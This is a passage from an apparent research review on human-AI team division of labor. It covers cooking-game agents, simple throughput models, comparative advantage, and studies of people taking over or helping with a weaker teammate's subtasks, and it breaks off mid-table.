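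A good score makes this worse. A player who follows "win stay, lose shift" has no reason to change anything while the soups keep coming, and changing means risking a slower soup. A simple calculation shows when that risk is worth taking. Suppose a failed test costs the person *t* seconds, and a successful one means that the agent can take over plating, which saves *g* seconds on each of the *n* soups that remain. If *p* is the chance that the agent has improved, testing it pays off on average when

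p × g × n > (1 − p) × t

If a failed test wastes 20 seconds and an improved agent saves 5 seconds per soup, testing the agent with ten soups left is worthwhile when the chance that it has improved is above 29 percent. With only two soups left, the chance must be above 67 percent. Testing is therefore most worthwhile early, or when the person will work with the same agent for a long time. This calculation assumes that one attempt shows what the agent can do, but an unreliable agent would need several.

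If the person always plates, an agent that is still learning gets almost no practice at plating in that kitchen. It also earns the same points when the person delivers a soup as when it delivers one itself, so training may strengthen the habit of avoiding the dishes that made the person take over.

This doesn't affect the fixed agents in most kitchen experiments, but it would matter for an agent that kept learning from its work with people. None of the studies described here measured this.

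The third experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues comes closest to addressing how roles settle over repeated play, although it involved only agents. They trained pairs of agents in kitchens of increasing size, where the added space didn't change the best way to play. For three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both agents to do everything. As the kitchen and the area open to the agents grew, average specialization rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, and average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. For one-onion soup, reward had no reliable trend.

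The researchers suggest that specializing is easier to learn because each agent has fewer paths and workstations to explore. Agents that learn together can therefore settle on a division of labor even when a different one would be better for the team. In this experiment, the difficulty of the learning problem held the agents back, and they had no human partner doing the work for them. The result makes it more plausible that learning agents get locked into poor roles, but it doesn't show that a partner compensating for them is the cause.

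### When both partners adapt

If both partners can change, each has to respond to behavior that may already be a response to their own. Training two agents together gives them practice at this, but like self-play, it can also leave them with habits that other partners don't share. In *NestRL*, agents trained together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75 percent of the time with others. Some agents that hadn't trained together failed as a pair even when both had learned to make the same recipe.

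The kitchen in these experiments offers three salads, and each salad needs one ingredient from each player's side. The players can't talk, so they have to settle on a salad by watching each other. *NestRL* trains agents for this in three stages:

1. The researchers write simple policies that don't take the partner into account.
2. They train a set of agents to adapt to these policies, which stay fixed.
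3. They freeze the agents from the second stage and train the final agent with them as partners.

The final agent therefore learns to work with partners that adapt, but the agent and its partner never change their policies at the same time, so they can't develop conventions that only they understand.

This agent succeeded 82 percent of the time with unfamiliar adaptive partners. The same design without the third stage succeeded 63 percent of the time, and a competing design improved from 35 to 92 percent when the researchers trained it in the new way. The gain therefore came largely from the training rather than the particular design.

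The agents also settled into leading and following, although nobody had programmed them to. The second-stage agents learned to wait to see what their partner was making. The final agent learned to choose first, and did so in about 80 percent of rounds. When it led, its partner adopted its choice 84 percent of the time.

In another version, each partner could make only some of the salads, which is closer to having a teammate with weak subtasks. The final agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while the partner reacted. Partners that could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those that could not. The agent succeeded 77 percent of the time overall, but it recovered poorly from a bad first guess. After a bad guess, it switched to something the partner could make 61 percent of the time, and only 21 percent of those rounds ended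 in success. When it didn't switch, the team always failed.

The researchers also tested the *NestRL* agent with 25 people, who each played two sets of five rounds with it and two with PACE, the strongest competing agent. Teams delivered a salad in 79.6 percent of rounds with the *NestRL* agent and 52.0 percent with PACE. The success rate with the *NestRL* agent rose over the five rounds. Some of that rise may have come from the people learning too, but the same people's success rate with PACE stayed flat.

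Every salad in this kitchen needs both players, so neither could take over the other's part. The results show how a person and an adaptive agent can agree on what to make, but not whether the person would hand back a subtask once the agent had become good at it.

An adaptive agent could also mistake a person's settled role for a limit on their abilities. The agent in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* looks back at each finished task, estimates which abilities would best explain what its partner did, and plans the next task accordingly. As the paper acknowledges, people rarely act like optimal planners. If a person has left the onions to the agent for twenty rounds, an agent like this might conclude that they can't carry onions and keep carrying them all itself.

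## When taking over a subtask raises team output

A stable division of labor is not necessarily good for the team. A person who delivers every soup has less time to carry onions, so taking over deliveries helps only if the agent does something more useful with the time it saves. A simple model of how fast each player works shows when that happens.

### A kitchen with one slow subtask

Suppose a game lasts 400 seconds and each soup needs two subtasks, loading and delivering. The person takes 10 seconds for either. The agent also loads in 10 seconds but takes 40 to deliver, so delivery is its weak subtask. Cooking and walking take no time, there are enough pots for both players, and the agent does whatever a free pot needs next. The person can therefore choose the agent's job without sending a message. If the person delivers every finished soup right away, the agent finds only empty pots and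 loads them.

| Arrangement | Seconds per soup | Soups in 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Person works alone | 20 | 20 |
| Each makes whole soups separately | Person 20, agent 50 | 20 + 8 = 28 |
| Person delivers, agent loads | 10 for each player | 40 |
| Person loads, agent delivers | Person 10, agent 40 | 10 |

These totals ignore the first few seconds, when there is nothing to deliver yet.

Of the 20 soups gained in the rise from 20 to 40, 8 come from the agent working alongside the person and 12 from dividing the work. Two people can also gain from working side by side without dividing the work. *Labor division in collaborative visual search*, a review, describes an experiment in which pairs who searched at the same time without being able to communicate were faster on average than individuals. So the fairest comparison for a takeover is usually the output of two players working separately,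 which is 28 soups here.

An agent that delivered in 10 seconds would also bring the team to 40, which makes it hard to judge agents by the score. In the model, taking over a subtask doesn't raise output if the agent does it as well as the person. This may be why soup totals didn't change when people took over deliveries from the capable agent that McDonald and Gonzalez tested.

Specializing in the wrong subtask is worse than not specializing. If the person only loads, the agent's slow deliveries limit the team to 10 soups, half as many as the person would make alone.

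### Who should take which subtask

Economists answer this question with comparative advantage, which depends on what each player gives up, rather than absolute advantage, which just means being faster. The agent could load four pots in the time it takes to make one delivery, while the person could load only one in the time they take to deliver. The person gives up less by delivering, so they have the comparative advantage in delivering and the agent has it in loading.

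The theory comes from the economist David Ricardo. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) explains that the theory implies a less effective agent can help a more effective one, even if the latter is better at every task. Suppose the agent in the kitchen now takes 20 seconds to load, so the person is faster at both subtasks. If the person only delivers, the agent loads 20 pots, so the team makes 20 soups and the person is idle half the time. If the person loads during that idle time, the team makes 30.

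To work this out, let *T* be the length of the game and *N* the number of soups. The person takes p_L seconds to load and p_D to deliver, and the agent takes a_L to load. The agent loads T/a_L pots, and the person loads the rest and delivers everything:

p_D × N + p_L × (N − T/a_L) = T

Solving for *N* gives

N = [T / (p_L + p_D)] × (1 + p_L/a_L)

The part in square brackets is what the person would make alone, which is 20. An agent that loads half as fast as the person adds half of that, or 10 more. The formula holds if the agent takes at least as long to load as the person takes to deliver.

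Working separately, the same two players would make about 27 soups, so dividing the work now adds only about 3. If the agent also takes 40 seconds to load, it is equally slow at both subtasks, and the players make 25 soups whether they divide the work or work separately. The person still delivers four times as fast as the agent, but taking over delivery no longer raises the total.

Comparative advantage matters here because both players can work at once. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents in a maze where a person and an agent each had a figure to move to the same target, but only one figure could move per turn. A move by the player farther away therefore wasted a turn, so the player with the shorter route should have made all the moves. Li and colleagues call the shorter route a comparative advantage, but in this report's terms it is an absolute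 advantage.

On each turn the agent decided who would move. Three of the four models could solve almost every maze alone. They nearly always took the first move when their route was shorter or the routes were equal, and gave it to the person about 80 percent of the time when the person's route was shorter. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22 percent of mazes alone and showed no such pattern. An agent that needs help may therefore be bad at judging when to ask for it, leaving the person to decide when to take over. This is only weak evidence, because the study tested four models and four of the researchers played the human part.

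### Leaving the agent something useful to do

The team makes 40 soups only if the agent loads pots while the person delivers. If the agent stands in a corner instead, the person has to load as well and the total falls to 20. The team would then do better to let the agent make its 8 slow soups.

In one factory, a slow robot that solders cables onto electric motors raised output because its human partner could do other work in the meantime. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who all work for the company that developed the robot, describe it in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*. Engineers assigned the roles rather than letting them emerge, but the same arithmetic applies.

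Before the robot arrived, one worker did three jobs in sequence for each motor. Running a machine that dips circuit boards took 73 seconds, soldering took 163 including the time to move between jobs, and testing took 84, or about 319 in total. The robot was slower at the soldering itself, averaging 159 seconds compared with 141 for experienced workers. But while it soldered, the worker could do the other two jobs, which took about 156 seconds. Kim and colleagues estimate that this cut the time per motor at this stage to between 160 and 176 seconds, which would raise the stage's output by 81 to 99 percent. In a run of just over five hours, the robot finished 108 motors, or one every 172 seconds.

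Two of its 324 soldering operations failed, and the worker fixed each one in about 47 seconds. This compensation added only about 0.5 percent to the production time. The estimated gain for the whole production process was about 5 percent, much smaller than for this stage, because making a motor takes more than 50 minutes in total.

The kitchen evidence is less direct. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents in a ring-shaped kitchen, first with simulated partners and then with 36 people. The agent that had learned only by imitating recorded play scored lowest with the simulated partners. With people, it averaged 51 points, compared with 40.5 for an agent trained with a varied set of partners. People could adapt to what the imitating agent did badly, while the simulated partners had fixed preferences. The result fits the idea that people made good use of the agent's remaining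 abilities, but team scores can't show whether they took over its weak subtasks.

A weaker partner can also help a stronger one solve problems. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with AI than alone, and that they still gained when the model scored below a typical person. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on problems that it got wrong. This evidence is about solving a problem together, which isn't the same as dividing it into subtasks.

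### When the person becomes the bottleneck

Now suppose the person takes 20 seconds to deliver a soup but still loads in 10, and the agent again loads in 10 and delivers in 40. Working separately, they would make 21.3 soups. If the person takes over every delivery, they make 20, because the person can deliver only one soup every 20 seconds and the agent is idle for half the game.

The person still has the comparative advantage in delivering, so they have picked the right subtask but taken too much of it. The best total is 24 soups, with the person delivering 20 and the agent loading all 24 and delivering the other four. To reach that total, the person has to leave a few full pots for the agent, even though the agent is half as fast at emptying them.

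Team output can also suffer when nobody can take over a weak member's subtask. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents write a simple Snake game, each in a fixed role: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer or tester. The researchers then gave one role at a time to a weaker model. When the engineer was weak, the project failed, although the team kept producing work. A weak member in any other role lowered the share of required features that the team completed.

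When several members were weak, the effects multiplied:

P(team) = P(m₁) × P(m₂) × …

Here P(m₁) is the team's performance when only the first member is weak, as a fraction of the strong team's performance. If one weak member alone would cut performance to 80 percent and another alone to 70 percent, the two together would cut it to 56 percent, so the team does worse than its weakest member alone would suggest.

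In the kitchen model, by contrast, only the slowest subtask limits output. If the roles are fixed and the agent takes 40 seconds per delivery, the team makes 10 soups whether the person loads in 10 seconds or 30. The difference is probably because slow loading doesn't spoil the soup, while a bad software design makes the engineer's job harder. If so, taking over a weak subtask may help more than the kitchen model suggests in projects where mistakes carry forward. But Xu and colleagues tested one small program, with about ten runs per team. Their teams included no people, and no agent could take over another's role.

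### The cost of handing work over

When two players divide the work on a soup, one has to pass it to the other. Suppose this takes *h* seconds of each player's time per soup, perhaps because they have to check the pot and get out of each other's way. The team then makes 400 / (10 + h) soups. At 2 seconds per handover, the total falls from 40 to 33. At 4.3 seconds, the team does no better than if the players worked separately, and at 10 seconds, it does no better than the person alone.

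Handovers cost more when someone has to check the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a company that assigns each step of a job to a person or to AI. The AI can do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the final output. If the output is wrong, the AI repeats the whole run. One of their examples has these three steps, with costs in units of the person's time:

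| Step | Cost if the person does it | Cost of checking one AI attempt | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

The second step is the AI's weak subtask. Leaving it to the AI and checking each attempt would cost 3.5 / 0.3 = 11.7 on average, compared with 6 for the person, so it looks better for the person to do it. If each step goes to whichever has the lower cost for that step alone, the person does the first two and the AI does the third, at a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4.

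If the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the final result, the total effort is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. Taking over the second step would interrupt the AI's run, so the person would also have to do or check the first step, which takes a lot of effort. Leaving the second step to the AI therefore takes less effort overall, even though the AI fails at it seven times out of ten.

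This result depends on the final check catching every error and on failed attempts having no downside beyond the time spent checking them. Demirer and colleagues also found that companies are more likely to use AI for a step when AI does the neighboring steps. That fits the model but doesn't show that these companies have found the cheapest arrangement.

Experiments with AI agents suggest that coordination can do more harm than good. In *CooperBench* (2026), coding agents that worked together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload, although newer agents may do better. In 1,482 simulated sessions, Kotalwar and colleagues found that adding collaborators could lower performance if the team had no structure for coordinating. Results improved, especially in three-member teams, when members shared a memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions. Neither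 experiment measured how much time or effort handovers take for a real person.

### Agents that get in the way

An agent can also slow the person down by standing in their path. If this raises the time for each delivery from 10 seconds to 25, the team makes 16 soups, fewer than the 20 the person would make without the agent there. Going back to making whole soups separately would help a little, even if the agent kept blocking the person. The person would need 35 seconds per soup and make about 11, and the agent would make 8, for a total of about 19, which is still slightly fewer than 20.

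Interference doesn't always lower the team's total. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people and agents caught moving targets for points. Either player could catch any target, so the game tests interference but not the takeover of a weak subtask. One of the five agents ignored what the person was doing and often took targets the person was already chasing. People scored lowest when they played with this agent.

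But when at most five targets could appear at once, teams with this agent had the highest average score, because the agent caught enough to make up for what the person lost. With up to 15 targets, teams with a more considerate agent scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An agent that gets in the way therefore lowers the team's score only if the person loses more than the agent adds. People still disliked this agent and chose it over another only 20 to 23 percent of the time.

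### Knowing what a partner can't do

The model assumes that the person knows how fast the agent is at each subtask. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* examines how much such knowledge helps when the agent is the one adapting. The agent infers which skills its partner lacks by simulating each finished task under 500 guesses about those skills and keeping the guesses whose simulated results are close to what happened.

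In a simulated household, a robot and a simulated human cleaned objects and put them away. One version of the human could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. Another could do everything except put objects down in the bedroom and living room. Both could correct the robot when its plan conflicted with theirs. At first they corrected about 75 percent of its actions. After several tasks, the rate fell below 5 percent for the less capable human and below 30 percent for the more capable one.

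The results were weaker in a version of Overcooked. The agent learned to give its partner fewer impossible actions, but corrections barely fell when the partner couldn't handle vegetables or when they couldn't chop or deliver. Corrections fell modestly when the partner couldn't handle plates or deliver. The researchers think this is because the kitchen allows many equally good plans, so knowing what a partner can do isn't enough to predict which plan they will choose.

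The same thing happens in the rate model. With a fully able agent, the team makes 40 soups whichever player delivers, or if each player makes whole soups. With an agent that delivers slowly, the team makes 40 only if the other player delivers. A known weakness can therefore make it easier to agree on who does what. This may be one reason the robot needed less correction with the less capable partner, although the experiment didn't test this.

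The method judged the skills of real people less accurately than those of simulated ones. The researchers recorded 15 people playing 225 games of Overcooked with some of their actions disabled. When the method compared each guess with a single simulated game, it misjudged between 46 and 75 percent of the skills, depending on which skills were missing. Comparing each guess with many different simulated games reduced this to between 27 and 39 percent. The estimates came from recordings, so no agent used them to help these players.

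These experiments measured corrections, agreement between plans, and impossible actions, but not how much the teams produced. In the table-clearing experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, where the person adapted to the robot, learning the robot's limit early did raise the team's score.

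## When people take on too much

In the rate model, a team can end up with fewer soups if the person takes over every delivery than if they leave some to a slow agent. The model doesn't test whether people take on the right share, but an experiment with a robot suggests that they may take on too much even when they know how fast each teammate works.

### A Lego team with a robot that could only fetch

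Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, set up a small assembly line in a laboratory, where a participant, a mobile robot and a human assistant built a Lego model from eight kits of parts. For each kit, someone had to check and fetch the parts, and then someone had to assemble them. The participant and the assistant, who was one of the experimenters, could do both. The robot could only fetch, and it took 120 seconds per kit, much longer than most people.

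The 24 participants first fetched and built all eight kits alone while the researchers timed them. They then did three rounds with the team, in varying order. In one round the robot allocated all 16 subtasks. In another the participant chose their own subtasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the remaining round the participant allocated everything. The robot always decided the order of the subtasks. In the two rounds where participants allocated subtasks, they received a list of how long each teammate would take on each one.

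The robot's scheduling program tried to keep the heaviest individual workload as light as possible. It looked for the allocation that minimizes

max(W_person, W_robot, W_assistant)

where each W is the total time that one teammate needs for their subtasks. The researchers compared the workload people gave themselves with the one they got under this schedule:

| Who allocated the subtasks | Planning time | Assembly time | Person's own workload |
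|---|---|---|---|
| Robot allocated everything | 30 s | 520 s | Baseline |
| Person chose their own | 108 s | 564 s | 12% more |
| Person allocated everything | 315 s | 582 s | 11% more |

Planning and assembly together took about 550 seconds when the robot allocated everything and about 900 when the person did. People also assembled faster with practice, taking 585 seconds in their first round and 519 in their third. That improvement is as large as the difference in assembly time between the arrangements, but varying the order of the arrangements should have evened out the effect of practice.

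The extra work could explain why assembly was slower when people chose their own subtasks. If the person was busy for all 520 seconds and finished last, 12 percent more work would add about 62 seconds, which is more than the measured delay of 44 seconds. But the researchers didn't test whether the extra work caused the delay. People may also have picked subtasks that fitted together badly, since only one teammate at a time could use each of the two fetching stations.

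People varied widely around the averages. The standard deviation for those choosing their own subtasks was about 26 percentage points, so if the values followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the participants took on less work than the robot would have given them.

It's also unclear whose work people took. The robot couldn't build, so anyone who took on extra building took it from the assistant. Extra fetching could have come from the robot, which was weak at fetching in the sense that it was slower than people. Taking that work would be compensation, but more than the team needed, because the robot's schedule already allowed for its slowness. The published results give only each person's total workload, so readers can't tell the two cases apart.

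### The same job with a human co-leader

Gombolay and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a person, the "human co-leader", in place of the robot. This person could only fetch parts, worked at the robot's pace and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same program produced the actual schedule. To explain the slow fetching, they told participants in both experiments that the co-leader was doing an extra check on the parts.

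When people chose their own subtasks, they took about 11 percent less work than the schedule would have given them with the human co-leader, and about 12 percent more with the robot. The gap of about 23 percentage points was statistically significant, but the 11 percent reduction was not significant by itself after a correction for multiple tests. When people assigned all the subtasks, the gap was much smaller. They gave themselves 7 percent more work with the human co-leader and 11 percent more with the robot.

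The slow fetching can't explain the difference, because the co-leaders were equally slow. Something about working with a robot may have mattered, but the researchers ran the second experiment as a follow-up, so they didn't randomly assign participants to the two co-leaders.

The workload result with the robot was also post hoc, meaning the researchers noticed it only after looking at their data. Such patterns are more likely to be due to chance than ones predicted in advance. Gombolay and colleagues then tested the pattern as a hypothesis in the second experiment, where people overall did not take on more than their share. Nobody in that experiment worked with a robot, so the hypothesis about robots still lacked an independent test.

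### Why people may have taken more

Scheduling three teammates is hard, and one participant called it "a headache". This probably explains why people spent five minutes planning when they allocated everything, but it explains the extra workload less well. Choosing only one's own subtasks is much easier than allocating all 16, yet people took on about as much extra work in both cases. When choosing their own subtasks, people also took on less work with the human co-leader, even though the puzzle was just as hard.

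Some people may have liked certain subtasks. One participant preferred to choose, even if it took slightly longer, because "some tasks are more fun for me than others". But the fetching and building were the same in both experiments, and the group with the human co-leader showed no significant preference for either. The researchers hadn't asked the robot group which they preferred. In later experiments, Gombolay (2017) found that people's workload and their preferences about how to work interact in complex ways, and concluded that a team has to balance the two to run smoothly.

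Distrust fits the comparison between the two co-leaders better. People with the human co-leader agreed more strongly that the two of them trusted, respected and understood each other. Someone who doubts that a robot will bring the parts has a reason to fetch them personally. However, this reason should apply equally when the person allocates everything, and in that case the gap between robot and human nearly disappeared.

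Participants also trusted the robot with the schedule. The researchers had expected them to prefer partial control, but participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated all the tasks. However, people can trust a program to plan and still doubt that a machine can carry boxes.

That preference may depend on how much effort it takes to control who does what. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people assembled puzzle pieces alongside a robot that either followed their spoken requests or divided the work by its own rules. Only one participant preferred the robot's rules. Making a spoken request is much less work than writing out 16 assignments. Most participants also didn't understand how the robot's rules divided the work.

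Gombolay and colleagues suggest another explanation, the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long a job will take them and overestimate how long it will take others. They think this tendency may be stronger when people work with a robot. But participants didn't have to estimate anything, because they could see everyone's times.

People may not fully believe such numbers, though. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images with a simulated AI system. In each round, people could accept the system's answer or rely on their own. As they saw its results, they revised their estimate of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.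 Their decisions to accept its answers followed these estimates. Among people who considered the system equally accurate, those with more confidence in themselves accepted fewer of its answers.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who ended one task rating the system 10 points higher started the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher. If the same holds in a kitchen, a person who has watched an agent fail at plating may doubt its loading too, and take over a subtask that it does well. Participants in this experiment learned about the system from its answers, whereas the Lego builders read a list of times, so the experiment shows only that the builders could have discounted those times.

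Novelty could also be the reason. Each person spent about 90 minutes in the Lego experiment and tried each arrangement once. Gombolay and colleagues note that the tendency could wear off as the work becomes routine. No arrangement lasted long enough to show whether people would give the robot more to do after watching it deliver a few kits on time.

None of these explanations fits everything. When people choose their own subtasks, distrust of the robot's work is probably the most plausible one. This doesn't mean that people take on too much with every artificial teammate.

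Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, found the opposite with a language-model agent. In October 2024 they had 2,234 people create advertisements, each working either with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model. Both partners could write text, choose images and send messages. The agent did 58 percent of the text work in its teams. The average for a human partner is 50 percent by definition, since each member of a human pair is the other's partner.

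The teams with an agent produced better text but worse images, and the text was better in teams that left more of it to the agent. People also left more of the writing to the agent within minutes of praising its work. They seem to have learned what it could do and then relied on it. The agent wrote quickly and took instructions in plain language, while the robot in the Lego experiment was slow and could do only one kind of job. So whether people take on too much may depend on what the agent can do and how easily they can direct it.

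### Helpers who neglect their own work

The Lego experiment measured how much work people took on, but not what happened to the rest of their duties. In *Harmful Help*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues studied this directly in human teams. They assigned 272 students to 68 teams of four, which played a 30-minute round of the same kind of radar simulation used in the 2011 experiment on confident teams. Each member defended a quarter of the screen.

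In some teams, the researchers gave each member 36 of the 144 radar tracks. In the others, one member got 72 and the other three got 24 each. As in the 2011 experiment, the researchers measured help in one particular member's quarter. In teams with an overloaded member, this was that member's quarter. They also counted the enemy tracks that the helpers let through in their own quarters.

When workloads were even, teams that gave more help also neglected more of the helpers' own work. When one member was overloaded, help was not significantly related to neglect. This makes sense because the helpers in those teams had only two thirds as many tracks of their own and could spare the time. Among teams with the same distribution of work, those whose helpers let more tracks through scored lower.

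The evidence that helping leads to neglect is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Across all 68 teams, more help went with less neglect (a correlation of −0.27). The paper counts this as support for its prediction, although the correlation is in the opposite direction. This is probably because teams with an overloaded member gave far more help, and their helpers had fewer tracks to neglect. Only the analysis that separates these teams from the others supports the paper's claim. Even in that analysis, the researchers didn't control how much anyone helped, so poorly organized teams may have both helped at the wrong moments and let more tracks through.

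Help also had a delayed downside. After ten minutes of planning, the same teams played another 30-minute round with the work divided differently. Members who had received a lot of help in the first round cleared fewer tracks in the second, even after the researchers allowed for how many they had cleared before and how heavy their new workload was. The effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in help received went with a decrease of a quarter of a standard deviation in later work (standardized coefficient −0.25).

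The decrease appeared only when a teammate could automatically see the member's workload, as in about 21 of the 68 teams. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that such a teammate could support a request for help, so the member could count on getting it. They proposed that people who receive a lot of help come to doubt their ability, feel less responsible for their work and put in less effort. They measured the work but not the doubt or the effort, so this explanation remains an interpretation.

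### When helping pays

Porter, Gogus and Yu (2010), in *When Does Teamwork Translate Into Improved Team Performance?*, found that help improved performance only in teams with a workload problem. They used the same kind of radar simulation, and one member of every team faced most of the enemy tracks. In teams with the workload problem, that member had the same equipment as everyone else. In the other teams, that member had all four of the team's tanks, its most powerful vehicles, and could manage without help.

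Each team played two 30-minute rounds. Help improved scores only in the first round. In the second, it had no significant effect in either kind of team. When the busy member had the tanks, help didn't raise the score, but it didn't significantly lower it either.

Porter and colleagues attribute the change to members' growing skill. The average score did rise, from about 35,700 points to 39,300, but they didn't measure individual skill. The evidence for the first-round benefit is also weak, because it met only a looser standard of statistical significance than researchers normally use. The difference between the rounds among teams with the problem did meet the usual standard.

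The benefit of monitoring each other's performance, by contrast, lasted through both rounds. Porter and colleagues argue that monitoring takes only attention, while helping also takes action. A member who watches a teammate can also see when the teammate no longer needs help.

Both radar experiments therefore suggest that helping is worthwhile when the teammate can't manage and the helper has time to spare. *Harmful Help* mainly concerns the helper's spare time, while Porter and colleagues focus on the teammate's ability to cope. A person who plates soups while a pot cooks meets both conditions if the agent never plates. But if the person leaves an empty pot to plate a soup that the agent was about to collect, the agent didn't need the help and the person had a pot to fill.

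### Which costs apply to an agent

The finding that helpers neglect their own work applies most directly to AI teammates, because it depends on the person's time and attention. A person who rushes to plate every soup can leave pots empty whether the teammate is a student or a program. This neglect should be worst when the person already has a full share of the work, as in the radar teams with even workloads. It could be even worse if people also take on more work alongside a robot, as they did in the Lego experiment.

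An agent with a fixed policy can't lose motivation as the members who received help did. It can't feel less responsible or lose confidence, and it will respond to the same kitchen state in the same way no matter how many soups the person has plated. If it does less in a later round, something else must be the cause, such as the person standing where it would otherwise have gone.

Other agents could show a similar decline for different reasons. An agent that keeps learning gets less practice at a subtask the person always does. A language-model agent might start leaving charts to the person because its message history shows that the person finished the last five. Clearing the history would then restore its earlier behavior, but this wouldn't work for a discouraged teammate. These experiments tested neither possibility.

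If help stopped being useful in the radar teams because the busy members improved, it shouldn't stop being useful with a fixed agent for that reason, since an agent that can't plate in the first round still can't in the twentieth. The risk of giving unnecessary help is greater with an agent that learns or that its developer updates between sessions.

People might also make less effort when an agent does most of the work, as the students who received a lot of help seem to have done. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people working with an agent made 73 percent fewer edits to the text themselves. But they also sent more messages and submitted 50 percent more advertisements per person, so they seem to have moved from writing to directing rather than making less effort.

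### More collaborators, lower scores

Extra work can also fail to help because the team never uses it. Kotalwar and colleagues examined this in their 1,482 simulated sessions, in which 13 team set-ups each attempted the same 38 archaeological data-analysis tasks three times. A typical task was to use several data files to find the century in which copper use first peaked.

The basic team was one language-model agent. The researchers added a simulated data specialist, a simulated researcher or both. The same model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every role, with different instructions. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1:

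| Team | Average score | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | None |
| Agent and data specialist | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 3.5 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 6.1 |
| Agent and both, with rules for coordinating | 0.76 | 18 |

Each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07, so the drop from 0.71 to 0.63 could be partly chance. One session on the copper question shows how such a drop might happen. The data specialist asked for broader evidence, but nothing required the agent to wait for it. The agent used an unsuitable method and answered the 9th century BCE, when the correct answer was the 35th century BCE.

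The coordination rules combined required approvals with a shared memory that recorded who knew what and who was responsible for what. Three-member teams did worse with either part alone than with both, scoring 0.69 with only the shared memory and 0.64 with only the approvals.

With both parts in place, the simulated people averaged 2.2 actions per session instead of 1.6, while the whole team's total barely changed. Scores also rose. The teams without rules probably had trouble because the agent could finish the answer without using the added members' work, not because those members did too much.

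The study is a useful warning about unassigned work, but it can't show how much real people would take on. The simulated people didn't get tired, and they ran on the same model as the agent, so they weren't making up for anything it did badly. They also saw only their own past actions, while the agent saw everyone's. By contrast, a designer sharing a canvas with an agent can at least see what it has changed.

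## How the team score can hide an agent's failures

The better people compensate for an agent's weaknesses, the less those weaknesses lower the team score. A short proof gives the size of this effect.

### Why adaptation narrows the gap

Suppose an evaluator compares a strong agent with a weak one by having people play with each. Let S(h, a) be the team score when the person behaves in way *h* and plays with agent *a*. Call the strong agent *s* and the weak one *w*, and let h_s and h_w be the behaviors that score highest with each of them. People who adapt fully use h_s with the strong agent and h_w with the weak one. The gap between the two scores is then no larger than it would be if people kept the behavior that suits the strong agent:

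S(h_s, s) − S(h_w, w) ≤ S(h_s, s) − S(h_s, w)

The proof takes two lines:

1. No behavior scores higher with the weak agent than h_w, so S(h_w, w) ≥ S(h_s, w).
2. Subtracting the larger of these numbers from S(h_s, s) leaves the smaller gap.

The two gaps differ by S(h_w, w) − S(h_s, w), which is what people gain by adapting to the weak agent. Each soup they gain this way reduces the difference between the agents' team scores by one soup. In the kitchen model, a person who always loaded pots would make 40 soups with a fast-delivering agent and 10 with a slow one, but a person who takes over deliveries when the agent is slow makes 40 with either.

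There is a limit in the other direction too. People who adapt fully do at least as well with the strong agent as they would by treating it like the weak one, so

S(h_s, s) − S(h_w, w) ≥ S(h_w, s) − S(h_w, w)

If the strong agent scores at least as high as the weak one whatever the person does, the right-hand side can't be negative. Full adaptation can then make the weak agent look as good as the strong one, but no better.

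### When people adapt imperfectly

People rarely find the best behavior, but the first inequality still holds as long as they do at least as well with the weak agent as they would by treating it like the strong one. If a person adapts only partway, the team score hides part of the agent's weakness.

The inequality fails if the person reacts to the weak agent in a way that lowers the team's score. In the kitchen model, suppose the person takes 20 seconds to deliver a soup. The team makes 21.3 soups if the person and the weak agent work separately, but only 20 if the person takes over every delivery. The team would make 33.3 soups if the same person worked separately from an agent that does either subtask in 10 seconds. The takeover therefore widens the gap between the agents from 12 soups to 13.3. This makes the weak agent look slightly worse than it is, because the score includes the effect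 of the person's mistake.

People can also fail to adapt to the strong agent, for instance by keeping a role they settled into with a weaker one.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured all four combinations of behavior and system, although their participants were using image models rather than sharing a kitchen. In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing descriptions, called prompts, for a model that turned them into images. Some people used DALL-E 2 and others used the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The researchers later ran each group's prompts on both models and measured how similar the images were to the target. The table shows the differences from the lowest result, on a scale where identical images score 1:

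| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
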